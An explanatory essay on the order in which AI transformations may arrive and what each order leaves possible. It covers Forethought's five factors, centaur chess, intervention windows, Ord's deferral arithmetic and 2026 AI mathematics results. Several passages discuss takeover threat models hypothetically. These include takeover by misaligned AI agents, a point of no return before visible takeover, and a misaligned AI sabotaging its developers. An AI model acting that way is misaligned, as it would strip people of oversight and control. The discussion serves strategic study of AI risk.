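# The order of AI transformations: which are likely to come first, and what each order leaves possible

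## What the question of order means

Artificial intelligence (AI) could change how AI is made, what economies produce, how people learn things and reach decisions, who can attack or defend whom, and how factories run. These changes will not all come at once. The question of order is which of them will come early, how quickly each will run, and what the sequence leaves people able to do about the later ones. A timeline, by contrast, gives the year in which AI reaches some level of ability. Two people who agree on that year can still disagree about what the world will look like then.

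A transformation here is a change caused by AI that alters who holds power, what tools exist or how institutions work. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) reviewed earlier technological upheavals and found that all were practically irreversible: no motivated group could have undone them with the will, knowledge and resources available by then. The upheavals varied greatly in breadth. Electricity spread through nearly every sector, while nuclear weapons changed warfare and relations between great powers but had far fewer economic uses. So even a narrow transformation may constrain much of what follows if it comes early.

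### Basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive work, and superintelligence is AI that is much better at it than the best people. George Musser explained in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) that the two differ in level of ability, and that generality is a separate dimension. For example, a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (programs that learn to predict text) were general but barely articulate.

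People use "AGI" so loosely that some think it is already here. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, the company's president Greg Brockman said "I do think we're there", and Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither gave a definition or a test. No test is generally accepted. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks and colleagues, had proposed one that sets the bar at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult and scores AI from 0 to 100% on the kinds of cognitive tests that people take. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way, and that definitions confined to cognitive tasks leave out physical ones such as locomotion. The second objection matters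 here because an AI could pass every cognitive test while robots still did factory work poorly. Knowing the date of AGI, however one defines it, therefore wouldn't tell us when the physical changes will come.

An intelligence explosion is rapid AI progress driven by AI systems that improve AI. The statistician I. J. Good gave the basic argument in 1965. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that far surpassed people at all intellectual work would design better machines than people can, and those machines would design still better ones. Takeoff is the transition from AI that automates all or part of AI research to superintelligence. A takeoff may last months or many years, though the word suggests speed.

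### When a technology exists, spreads and has an effect

People who ask when a technology "arrives" often treat three dates as one: when the ability first exists, when its use becomes common, and when that use has changed how society works. The spread of use between the first date and the second is called diffusion.

Electricity shows how many years can separate the three. Light bulbs were available by 1879 and generating stations stood in New York and London by 1881, yet an observer in 1900 would have found little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient, as History News Network recounts. According to David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999), electricity's share of the power driving American factories passed one half only around 1919 and neared 80% in 1929. Manufacturing productivity, measured as output relative to inputs of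 labour and capital, had grown by less than 1% a year for some thirty years. From 1919 to 1929, roughly four decades after the first generating stations, it grew by more than 5% a year.

Factories needed the ability to use electric power to make large gains from it, but for forty years that ability was not nearly enough. A steam-powered factory ran off one large engine, with belts carrying the power to machines on several floors. Factories that adopted electricity often kept this arrangement and just added motors, each turning a section of shafting for a group of machines. The large gains came when every machine got its own motor. Factories could then remove the heavy shafts, use a single-storey building, and set the machines out in the order the work required. But that meant building a new factory, and the old ones still worked well enough that replacing them did not pay. The price of power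 from regional utilities fell substantially only after 1914–1917. David and Wright also give weight to the end of mass immigration from Europe, which had little to do with electricity. After it ended, industrial wages rose 50 to 70% relative to prices and firms reorganised their labour.

### Forethought's question and its five factors

In December 2025, Forethought, a research group that works on preparing for advanced AI, published *The first type of transformative AI?*, an essay about the order of AI transformations. Lizka, who co-authored it with Owen Cotton-Barratt and Oliver Sourbut, wrote that much discussion of AI risk seems to assume that the AI most worth preparing for will emerge in a "normal" world, one that earlier AI has not really changed. Lizka calls this default "present reality + AGI". If that assumption is wrong, much of the preparation could turn out nearly worthless.

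Forethought considers a defence of the assumption. If progress towards AGI is fast enough, or comes in a sharp enough jump, other AI technologies will have no time to develop and spread first, so today's world is the right backdrop for planning. Forethought replies that existing systems already seem close to what several transformations need, that technology rarely advances in large jumps, and that people can adopt a technology quite suddenly once it is good enough.

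The argument about jumps is weaker than it looks. Even with smooth progress in ability, AGI would arrive in a fairly ordinary world if that progress took five years and AI took forty years to spread, as electricity did. The two sides need to compare how fast ability improves with how fast AI spreads, and evidence about only one of these speeds cannot settle their disagreement.

Forethought sorts the candidates for an early transformation into five groups:

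- Economic: faster growth, advanced robots in factories and homes, shortages or gluts of resources such as energy.
- Scientific: quicker medical research, a rise in technological research generally, the automation of AI research.
- Epistemic, meaning how people come to know things and decide together: forecasting as routine as a weather report, misinformation tailored to each reader, new ways to coordinate.
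- Power and influence: mass unemployment, more centralised control of armies, closer democratic oversight, wide access to dangerous knowledge.
- Roughly existential: AI systems with a claim to moral consideration, emulated brains, takeover by AI agents whose aims conflict with human ones.

The groups are based on kind of effect and don't imply dates, and some transformations fit more than one group. Mass unemployment is listed under power, although it is just as much an economic change. A reader of the newsletter edition, Forethought's *Which type of transformative AI will come first?*, suggested AI agents that negotiate and sign contracts with one another on people's behalf, which would belong in at least two groups.

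Forethought proposes five factors for judging which candidates come early. The first is technical requirements, which covers what abilities a transformation needs, whether it needs a breakthrough, and whether a shorter path would work. The second is attention and investment, which covers who is already pushing to develop the technology, who will have a reason to push later, and whether social or political resistance stands in the way. The technical requirements for electricity were largely in place by the 1880s, but much of the investment waited for cheaper power and a decade in which building new plants was profitable.

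The third factor, time to transformation, is the lag between a working technology and a changed world. Forethought gives several reasons to expect this lag to be shorter for AI than it was for electricity. Smartphones, navigation apps and automated translation each went from niche to widespread in less than a decade, and about a billion people were using chatbots every week some three years after ChatGPT's launch. New AI tools can reach people inside products they already have, as spam filters did with email. Some technologies also need few direct users. Satellites, for example, improve everybody's weather forecast though hardly anybody handles satellite data. These are fair points, but the billion users are evidence about the second of the three dates, when a technology is in wide use. Transformation can come later, as it did for the factories of the 1910s, which already had plenty of electric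 motors.

Even enthusiasts have a poor record of forecasting this lag. Forethought quotes an optimistic 1991 case for hypertext publishing, made shortly before the web took off, which predicted that the medium would struggle to reach as many readers as serious books do.

The fourth factor, comparison, is whether the existence of one technology makes it likely that another already exists or is in use. An AI that could do all the work of AI researchers could presumably also write ordinary business software, so much of programming could almost certainly be automated by then, though firms might not have adopted the technology. This kind of reasoning can establish part of an order without establishing any dates.

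The last factor is deliberate effort. Technologists and funders may push one technology ahead of another because of what they expect it to do, so the order is partly a matter of choice. The five factors are a checklist, and Forethought does not weight them or rank the candidates, though it leans towards early changes in how people make sense of the world and make decisions. It says it is more confident that the question matters than that this answer is right.

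### Three periods in each domain

Jan Kulveit and Rose Hadshar wrote in 2023 that there is no single AI transition, because AI overtakes people at different times in different domains. They described three periods that each domain can pass through. In the human period, people clearly outperform AI, though AI begins to help a little towards the end. In the "cyborg" period, people and AI are comparably strong but good at different things, so a team of both beats either alone. In the AI period, AI is so far ahead that a human partner adds nothing or makes the result worse. A domain therefore has two transitions, one into the cyborg period and one out of it. Kulveit and Hadshar then placed programming, trading and visual art in the cyborg period, and chess, Go and shogi in the AI period. They allowed that the cyborg period might be very short, that a domain might skip it, and that some domains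 might never leave it.

Chess has gone through the whole transition. Garry Kasparov, the world champion, beat IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1996 and lost to it in May 1997. A year later he played a match in Spain in which both players consulted computers. Between 2005 and 2008, eight "freestyle" tournaments admitted people, programs and mixed teams, which players called centaurs. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) reports that a centaur consistently took first place, even though the programs of those years were already superhuman. An amateur entry skilled at using chess software won the first event, against a field that included grandmasters.

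The size of the centaurs' advantage depends on the measure. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* compares 850 performances from those tournaments with about as many by engines playing alone in the same years, using a later, stronger engine to rate the moves. Centaurs produced 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched the move this engine rated best, but their average error per move was slightly larger than that of the engines playing alone. So there was no date when centaurs were clearly best, even in chess, which people cite as the model case.

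In centaur chess, the human's job was mostly to decide which program to follow when several disagreed, until engines became so strong that this stopped being worth doing, as Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) describes. At a large freestyle event in 2017, an engine came first and the best centaur third. Engines of very different design later made the choice worthwhile again, but a program took over the choosing. Researchers combined up to ten differently trained systems, and the combination played better than DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero did alone.

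A simulation by Shoresh and Loewenstein suggests why the human share disappeared. They paired Maia, a network that imitates human players, with Leela, which learned only by playing itself, and had a "manager" program pick a move whenever the two disagreed. Scores run from 0 to 1, with a draw counting as half. Against the same opponent, Maia alone scored 0.40 and Leela alone 0.35. The pair scored about 0.50 with a strong chess engine as manager, and 0.54 with a manager that had learned by trial and error which partner's move to choose in each position. With an "oracle" manager that could simulate how both partners and the opponent would continue, they scored 0.80. When the researchers replaced Leela with much stronger versions, only the oracle still benefited from Maia. Maia still had moves worth playing, but the other two managers couldn't identify them. If that holds outside chess, a cyborg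 period can end while people still have something to contribute, because it has become too hard to tell which of their contributions are useful.

The three periods are defined by who performs best, so they show when an ability arrives rather than when it is widely used. A domain could enter its AI period while most organisations carried on as before. The periods also do not show how important a change is. The end of centaur chess, for example, changed very little outside chess. Kulveit and Hadshar therefore focus on domains where greater ability brings greater power, including AI research, persuasion, human coordination and the long-range planning needed to run a company. They also remark that people tend to see the decisive transition in their own field. A researcher readily sees how automated research would change persuasion, but may miss that automated persuasion could make whole lines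 of research unpopular.

### Gradual change, rapid change and the word "first"

In Forethought's view, most planning around AI considers only the most rapid and decisive transformations, while other people, perhaps in reaction, dismiss rapid ones altogether. But how quickly a transformation happens is separate from how decisive it is. The lockdowns of 2020 went from unthinkable to normal within months in many Western countries, and then they ended. Electrification took decades, and no country could now undo it without catastrophe. A gradual change gives institutions time to adjust, but once complete it can be just as hard to reverse as a rapid one.

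Gradual changes also have no obvious date. Forethought expects AI's transformations to build up fairly continuously and in parallel, at different speeds, and it uses "order" as shorthand for the order in which they cross certain thresholds. Which comes first then depends on the threshold. Suppose AI starts to change ordinary firms in 2023 and has remade most of them by 2040, while the automation of AI research starts in 2025 and is complete by 2030. The change in firms started first, but the automation of AI research finished first. Neither fact shows which mattered first, because a half-finished change can already alter what people are able to do. If job losses in 2027 brought a government with new priorities to power, the change in firms would have mattered before the automation of AI research was complete.

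This last sense is the one that matters for deciding what to work on, and it is also the hardest to date. Chess was among the first domains where the transformation finished, and among the least consequential. Forethought expects small transformations to generally come before big ones. A forecast that "AI research is transformed first" is vague unless the forecaster specifies the threshold. It might mean that AI writes most of a laboratory's code, or that the laboratory no longer needs its researchers, and the two could be years apart.

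## Why the order changes what can be done

An intervention is an action meant to make the arrival of advanced AI go better, such as a law, a research programme or a defensive technology. Its window is the period when people can carry it out and it would work. An early transformation can lengthen, shorten or shift the windows of interventions planned for later, because it changes who holds power, what tools people have and what they pay attention to.

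Forethought illustrates this with three hypothetical paths. On the path it calls a "silent intelligence explosion", AI has modest effects until a breakthrough sets off rapid progress. Superintelligence then arrives while governments and companies are still much as they are today, so planners can count on institutions they know. Preparing to automate safety research (the work of making AI systems do what people intend) looks especially valuable, and preparing a coordinated slowdown may be worth trying. Most other problems can wait until superintelligence can help with them.

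In a "turbocharged economy", AI agents spread through many industries first. Society learns by trial and error to live with agents of roughly human ability, some people become enormously rich, and many lose their jobs. By the time anyone can build AGI, AI is a far bigger political issue and quite different groups may be in power. A plan that depends on good relations with today's ministers therefore loses much of its value, while legal rules for AI agents become more useful.

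On the "epistemics first" path, AI becomes part of how people ordinarily find information, make decisions and coordinate. This may make it possible to negotiate agreements that are too large or complicated today. It then makes sense to lay the groundwork for ambitious plans now, and to give less priority to plans that depend on how today's institutions make decisions.

The same order of transformations can go well or badly. A turbocharged economy could produce a richer society that has practice deploying advanced technology and is willing to pay for safety, or it could produce a growing unemployed class and a small elite that makes the main decisions in private. For somebody trying to pass a safety law in 2030, that difference could easily matter more than which transformation came first.

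### Windows that close early

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, answer a sceptic who thinks people should now work only on alignment, which means making superintelligence pursue the aims people intend, and leave nearly everything else to superintelligence. The sceptic argues that if superintelligence has aims that conflict with human ones, it will take over and all other preparation will have been pointless, and that if it is aligned, people can use it to solve their remaining problems.

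MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some problems. Searching by hand for new drugs, for instance, has limited value if AI will soon do it far faster. But the sceptic assumes that AI able to help will arrive before the problems do. AI that disrupts how a society reasons may well arrive before AI that can help govern the disruption. People may well use AI to seize power before that help arrives, too. An AI system would find a takeover easier with the help of willing humans who already hold some power, so MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the danger of a human power grab earlier than that of a takeover by AI alone. Their argument shows only that a human power grab needs less capable AI, and whether one comes earlier also depends on whether anybody tries. A president or company head who succeeded would control the superintelligence that everyone else had hoped to ask for help.

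In other cases, the chance to influence a problem ends before the problem arrives. One reason is precedent. Governments are now setting norms for autonomous weapons, and those norms could affect how many countries build drone armies later. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on the use of outer space by around 2027. The last significant agreement stood effectively unchanged for nearly 60 years, so the next could still be in force when AI makes space industry practical.

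Lead times are another reason the order matters. Treaties and new institutions take years to negotiate, and officials need time to learn about a subject before they can decide well on it. Politicians and chief executives also hold office for years, so those in place when rapid progress begins may still be there when it ends. More AI labour would not shorten these periods by much. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the century after 1925 running ten times as fast, with people thinking and acting no faster than they did. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Equipment can have long lead times as well. A country that wants to monitor air and sewage for new diseases needs laboratories, sampling sites and trained staff, however good its plans are.

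Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will reach superintelligence first. In principle, the United States and China could each promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it got there first. Most parties would prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it, even though the average share is the same. Once one side has superintelligence, it no longer has a reason to share.

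This window probably starts to close sooner than that. A country that puts its chance of winning at 80% will want far more than half, so any earlier transformation that reveals the likely winner makes a deal harder, even if it has nothing to do with AI research. The promise must also bind the winner, and MacAskill and Moorhouse admit it is very hard to make such commitments credible. They hope AI could help. AI tools for verifying agreements might make the deal possible if they arrived while both sides still wanted it.

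The order largely determines how long machine learning researchers can influence AI companies by choosing whom to work for. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that these researchers form a union that refuses to serve companies or governments that cross agreed red lines. Most of their influence disappears once AI can do their jobs. If AI automates AI research before it changes most other work, they will be among the first to lose their bargaining power.

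### Losing influence before any visible takeover

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later led the *AI 2027* scenario project, argued in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* that planners should care most about the point of no return, when people who want to reduce the risk from AI can no longer reduce it much. He argued that planners often focus on the wrong event, since the point of no return could come years before AI holds any political control.

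Kokotajlo gives three examples. In one, a developer has a superhuman AI agent safely contained, but nobody knows how to align it, and competitors will release their own before anyone can persuade them of the danger. In another, fairly weak AI systems have spread through the economy. Their abilities improve faster than safety techniques, and they earn so much money that political opposition blocks any slowdown. In the third, AI is good at little except persuasion, but persuasion tools have made public debate so tribal that neither governments nor AI projects will take the risk seriously.

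These examples closely match what happens when each of Forethought's three paths goes wrong. In the economic and persuasion cases, the decisive loss happens while AI is still far from being able to seize power, so someone watching only for superintelligence would miss it.

A single point is a simplification, however, because when it becomes too late depends on who is acting and by what means. A government may be able to ban a product long after outside researchers have lost any say in how the company trains its models. Kokotajlo defines the point relative to the influence a particular group has now, and allows that the loss might be gradual and might have begun years ago. It therefore seems better to think of many deadlines at different times. The simplification still helps people avoid the common mistake of planning around the date of the takeover itself. Someone who expects an AI takeover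 in 2035 and starts a nine-year project in 2026 may finish years too late, because the ability to prevent the takeover may be lost well before it happens.

In a later interview with Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo discussed how an American president might pursue a deal with China in 2028 or 2029 to slow AI down. The first principle for such a policy was to buy time. A slowdown would extend many opportunities that last only until AI reaches certain capabilities, but not those that end on a fixed date, such as the close of a treaty negotiation.

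### What can wait for better help

The opposite mistake is to work now on something that later people will do far better. Lizka Vaintrob, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Rose Hadshar argue in *Which questions can't we punt?* that researchers who study AI strategy should defer, or "punt", more questions to people who will have more capable AI to help. These researchers already have more open questions than they have time for. At some stage AI will greatly increase their capacity, and more people will be paying attention too. Today's work on a question could then turn out to be worth orders of magnitude less, unless it informs a decision that people must make before that help arrives or makes the help arrive sooner.

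The authors define this early period as ending a month or two after the world's capacity for strategic research reaches 100 times today's level, which gives the new capacity time to produce something. They roughly guess that this is about five years away, with a range of 1.5 to 15 years.

Under this rule, researchers would postpone designing a legal system for coexistence with superintelligent agents, or deciding how to divide up galaxies. They would still ask which constitutional checks will stop working as AI takes over more of government, because a society cannot wait for those checks to fail before repairing them. Many subjects include both kinds of question. For example, researchers would postpone working out the exact conditions under which a misaligned AI would accept a deal instead of sabotaging its developers, but they would still ask whether AI systems able to make deals will appear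 before people want to make them.

The case for postponing research has several exceptions. Researchers should usually do a brief first analysis even of questions they postpone, in case they are wrong about what can wait. Some theoretical problems may need many years of sequential thought, which extra researchers working in parallel cannot replace. AI may learn to do research within existing concepts before it can devise good new ones, so developing clearer concepts now could make later AI labour more useful.

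The case for leaving strategic work to later AI depends on the order of transformations. If AI becomes good at strategic research early, the period that people must handle with little help from it may be fairly uneventful. If that ability comes late, the same period could include mass unemployment, new weapons and one or two changes of government. The authors say they do not know which to expect. The case also applies mainly to strategy, which is almost entirely thinking. It is weaker for disease monitoring, which needs laboratories that a hundredfold increase in thinking would not build.

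### How much to discount present work

Toby Ord, the philosopher who wrote *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk, agreed in a comment on the essay that timing matters, but thought it should not rule topics out. Suppose that work on some late problem would be worth *V* if no AI help ever came. With probability *p*, AI later does more than 100 times as much work on it, which leaves the present contribution worth less than *V*/100. Otherwise no appreciable help comes. The expected value is then roughly

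(1 − *p*) × *V* + *p* × *V*/100.

This gives 0.505*V*, or about half, at *p* = 50%, and 0.109*V*, or about a tenth, at *p* = 90%. A person's best project on one topic is quite often more than twice as valuable as their best project on another. If their best project on the late problem has that much of an advantage, they should stay with it even when *p* = 50% halves its value.

Ord extended the calculation to the whole field by assuming logarithmic returns, so that doubling the total work on a topic always adds the same amount of value. The value of one more unit of work is then inversely proportional to the work the field has already done. The best division of effort makes the last unit equally valuable on every topic, so for equally important topics the effort should be proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the chance of overwhelming AI help later. If 16 researchers cover three such topics,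 with *p* at 0%, 50% and 90%, then 10 should work on the first, five on the second and one on the third. This puts considerably more work into late problems than a quick first analysis would.

Ord noted that the choice between no help and overwhelming help is artificial, but adding a middle case changes little. Suppose there is a 25% chance of no help, a 25% chance that later work is ten times as large, and a 50% chance that it is 100 times as large. If the value of present work falls in proportion, it keeps 0.25 + 0.025 + 0.005 = 28% of its value. The case without help contributes 25 of those 28 percentage points, so people who disagree about deferral should mainly argue about how likely that case is.

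Cotton-Barratt accepted the mathematics and made two replies. The first was that a discount may be the wrong way to think about the problem. Someone who works on a late topic now is betting on worlds where AI help doesn't come in time, and should plan for those worlds explicitly. Those worlds probably look worse than worlds with timely help, but people today might have more or less influence over them. It may also be possible to make sure that the help arrives in time.

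Cotton-Barratt's other reply was about the probabilities. Ord had thought it hard to reach a 90% chance of large-scale AI help. Cotton-Barratt thought that some late decisions come so long after such help becomes easy that 90% is a safe estimate. He suggested that people before the industrial revolution could reasonably have predicted that there would be much more capacity for thinking about space strategy before anyone reached the Moon.

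Ord agreed about planning for specific worlds and trying to secure the help, but still doubted that many topics could pass 90%. The intelligence explosion might happen inside a company that does not share its tools or use them for this kind of work. AI might become superb at engineering well before it is good at philosophy. The analysis might also have to be ready early, because people need time to get used to new ideas. These doubts seem stronger than the Moon analogy, in which the extra capacity had well over a century to appear, whereas AI help might arrive within months of the decision. Cotton-Barratt's confidence seems more plausible for questions such as the division of galaxies, though.

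### A worked example

A small example with invented numbers can show when the order should change a decision. Suppose AI either automates AI research first or improves human judgement and coordination first. A funder can pay for only one of two preparations, and the table gives the value of each in arbitrary points.

| Preparation | AI research first | Judgement and coordination first |
|---|---:|---:|
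| Preparing to automate safety research | 10 | 4 |
| Groundwork for an ambitious international agreement | 2 | 8 |

Let *q* be the probability that AI research comes first. Preparing to automate safety research has an expected value of 10*q* + 4(1 − *q*) = 4 + 6*q*, and laying the groundwork for an agreement has an expected value of 2*q* + 8(1 − *q*) = 8 − 6*q*. The two are equal at *q* = 1/3. If *q* is higher than that, the funder should choose safety research, even at *q* = 0.4, when the other order is more likely.

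At *q* = 50%, safety research is worth 7 points and the agreement is worth 5. A funder who knew the order in advance would get 10 points half the time and 8 the other half, for an average of 9. Knowing the order is therefore worth 2 points more than choosing safety research without knowing it. At *q* = 90%, knowing the order adds only 0.4 points, because the funder would usually choose correctly without it. It adds the most, about 2.7 points, at the value of *q* where the two options are worth the same.

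Real forecasts are less reliable. Starting again from *q* = 50%, suppose a forecast is right 80% of the time whichever order is coming. A funder who follows it can expect 7.8 points, which is 0.8 more than without it and less than half the gain from certainty. A forecast that is right only 65% of the time is worth nothing, because even when it predicts that judgement and coordination will come first, the 35% chance that AI research comes first is enough to favour safety research.

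Research on the order is therefore valuable only if it could change what somebody does and arrives while they can still act on it. If preparing to automate safety research scored 9 points instead of 4 in the second column, it would be the better choice in both cases, and the funder would have no reason to pay for a forecast. Forethought thinks that understanding early transformations would guide action at least as much as understanding timelines does. That is plausible, but it depends on good interventions differing from one path to another, which Forethought has so far supported with sketches rather than detailed comparisons.

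### Planning only for AGI

According to Forethought, people who prepare only for AGI because they think it matters most in the end are implicitly betting that something close to a silent intelligence explosion will happen, or that the same interventions are best on every path. Forethought sees two ways to defend this bet. One is the argument, already described, that AGI will arrive before other AI technologies can spread, which corresponds to a high value of *q* in the worked example.

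The other defence is leverage, meaning how much difference a given effort makes if a particular scenario comes true. This defence can work even when *q* is low. If the silent path happens, few other people will have prepared for it, the stakes will be extremely high, and the world will be similar enough to today's for detailed plans to apply. Suppose these advantages raise the value of preparing to automate safety research from 10 points to 40 if AI research comes first. Preparing then becomes the better choice when *q* is above about 10%, instead of 33%. A funder could therefore reasonably plan only for the silent path, even while thinking it fairly unlikely.

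Forethought accepts that work on this path has outsized influence because it is neglected, but sees extra leverage elsewhere too. Only people alive now, before the first transformation, can shape it, while later people can work on later ones. People now can also predict its effects better than those of distant changes, and AI labour is less likely to swamp their contribution. Forethought adds that, in practice, people often seem poorly placed to help if a silent intelligence explosion happens. Still, the earliest change isn't necessarily the best target, since it may be small and work on some later problems has to start early.

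Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) attempts a numerical comparison of worlds in which AI fully automates AI research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. The date bears on the order of transformations because the 2027 world is still much like today's, while by 2035 current AI would have had a decade to spread. The value of trying to prevent an AI takeover is the reduction in its probability multiplied by how good the future would be without one. People who argue for focusing on short timelines tend to discuss only the reduction in probability.

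Forethought estimates that the future without a takeover is worth 30–50% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, mainly because a very early intelligence explosion carries a greater risk of extreme concentration of power. It is also worth 55–90% more than in the 2045 scenario, where authoritarian governments would probably have more influence. By these estimates, lowering the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would do as much good as lowering it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario.

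Forethought thinks researchers and policymakers who already know the field and can start immediately may well manage that. Funders probably can't, because new projects take time to absorb large sums. Work to improve the future in other ways, such as preventing coups or protecting public reasoning, has the most leverage if full automation is at least ten years away. Forethought describes the note as rough, and its percentages depend on political judgements that others could reasonably reverse. Even so, the leverage argument seems to justify an AGI-only focus for some specialists, but not for everyone.

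Forethought worries that the silent path gets too much attention because a world like today's is easier to picture than one that earlier AI has already changed. It does not call a focus on that path clearly wrong.

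## The order in which abilities have arrived so far

Computers overtook the best people at chess in the 1990s and at Go in 2016. Language models began to write fluent prose around 2022 and useful software soon afterwards, and in 2026 they began to settle famous open problems in mathematics. As of December 2026, machines have made no comparable progress at housework. A rule for predicting which abilities come next should first account for this sequence.

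Within mathematics, AI has generally learned what people find easy before what they find hard. AI systems still struggled with high-school problems in mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, and by the end of 2025 they were solving problems meant only for top experts. This pattern doesn't hold between fields. Very few people can prove a new theorem, but AI learned to do that before it learned to clear a table, which almost anyone can do.

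### Three predictors

The Institute for Progress, an American policy research group, offered a better rule in its essay *Preparing for Launch* (2025). AI can dramatically speed up work in a field if the field's knowledge is easy to tokenize (break into the small units of data that a language model reads) and if people can quickly check solutions and put new capabilities to use. The Institute thought that much of programming and parts of mathematics, chemistry and biology already met these conditions, but that particle physics did not, because its new data come from slow and expensive accelerator experiments.

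Quick checking helps both in training a model and in using it. During training, developers can let a model attempt a problem thousands of times and reinforce whatever a checker accepts, so a good checker partly makes up for a shortage of written examples. Leela, the self-taught chess program, is an extreme case. When people use the model, a checker picks out the correct answer from among many plausible wrong ones.

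Programming does well on all three predictors. Programmers have put enormous amounts of code online, a computer can run tests on a new program in minutes, and a company can send an update to its users the same day. The Institute notes that by 2024, AI was generating more than a quarter of the code that Google accepted into its products. However, a program can pass every test and still be insecure or hard to maintain.

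Biology is harder to place because its stages differ so much. Protein design has plenty of training data, and work on an AI model won a Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2024. But testing whether a designed molecule works as intended takes days or weeks in a laboratory, and a clinical trial takes years. The Institute also expects the American approval process to delay new drugs for years. Its example of exceptional speed is the first fully approved mRNA COVID vaccine, which took nine months with the government removing obstacles. The predictors therefore suggest that AI will design molecules early but improve health late, and that better models alone would not close the gap.

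The Institute does not discuss household robots, but its predictors also apply to them. Nobody has written down how hard to grip a wet glass, and no archive of such movements compares with the text on the internet. Anyone can see whether a robot has folded a shirt properly, but each real attempt takes time and a bad one may break something. Somebody must then build, sell and repair a machine for every home. All three predictors suggest that household robots should come late, and so far they have.

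The Institute assigns no weights to its predictors, and they can conflict. No program can reliably tell whether an essay is good, yet language models were writing passable essays early on, presumably because people had written so many. Perhaps plentiful data is enough to reach ordinary human level, and going far beyond it requires a quick, reliable way to check results. That would fit chess, Go and now mathematics, but the pattern was drawn after the fact from a handful of cases.

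### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is the best test of the rule, because its answers can be checked more conclusively than those of any other science. In July 2025, several models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) calls this the tipping point. However, Olympiad problems have known answers, and few people took the result as proof that success in research would follow.

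Research followed within a year. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, a language model first solved a fairly famous open problem in May 2026, when OpenAI settled Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture. In July, an AI model found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an algebra problem from 1939. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. It is one of the seven Millennium problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. On 6 October, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems at once.

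One of those papers made progress on the most famous problem of all, the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. It concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The zeros that matter lie in a vertical strip of the complex plane, with real parts between 0 and 1, and the hypothesis places them all on the centre line, at 1/2. Until October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a narrowing sliver at the edges. OpenAI's model then proved that no zeros have a real part above 7/8. By symmetry, this rules out zeros in an eighth of the strip on each side, as Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) explain in *On mass-produced math*.

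The number of primes below *x* can then differ from the standard estimate by at most roughly *x*^(7/8). The full hypothesis reduces this limit to roughly *x*^(1/2). For *x* = 10^16, ignoring smaller factors, that lowers the greatest possible error by a factor of about a million, from about 10^14 to about 10^8.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic who had worked with the company's AI, Claude, released the full proof. It is about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Williams thinks this is probably more Lean than people have ever written.

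The Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the proof the next day. They had to establish four things:

- The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. It already stood in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had vetted it.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same result.
- The theorem at the end of the code is the one in Mathlib. Two independent tools compared them.
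- Every step is valid. Several separately written checkers accepted the proof, including two that themselves come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false one.

A rival proof shows how much faster a proof can be checked when it is written in Lean. Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote a 900-page draft without AI and shared it with other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement. According to Williams, those mathematicians were still working through it several days after the communities had certified the far longer proof in Lean.

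Some results need no such machinery. A counterexample may take only a calculation to confirm, and Fortune (2026) reported that mathematicians had verified the Jacobian one by the next morning. Leech and colleagues classify just 78 of OpenAI's 372 results, or 21%, as counterexamples. The low share matters because if AI could produce only counterexamples, we could infer little from its success about mathematics as a whole.

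Understanding a proof takes much longer than checking it. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) is a 265-page guide written with the help of three AI systems. Its 22 November version reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen simpler claims and leaves the proofs of all thirteen to the Lean code. In October, Dana Moshkovitz, who had spent years on the Unique Games Conjecture, found OpenAI's proof of it too badly written to read without AI.

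### Counting what AI has solved

Announced successes are a poor measure of progress because companies choose what to announce. The October release is more informative than most because OpenAI disclosed that its model had attempted about 4,000 problems. The company published results on 372 of them. Leech and colleagues report full solutions for 63% of those 372 and special cases for another 27%. The model therefore fully solved about 234 problems, or 6% of those it attempted. The average result took about three hours of ordinary computing, at a cost they very roughly estimate at $100 to $1,000.

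Independent lists of problems also have flaws. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a website of Erdős's problems. Quanta Magazine (2026) reported that 111 of them went from "open" to "solved" in 2024 and the first eight months of 2025, but in some cases somebody had only rediscovered an old solution. In August, METR, which evaluates AI systems, looked at several older lists of well-known problems in *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026). It judged that mathematical discovery had probably sped up but that the acceleration was hard to benchmark.

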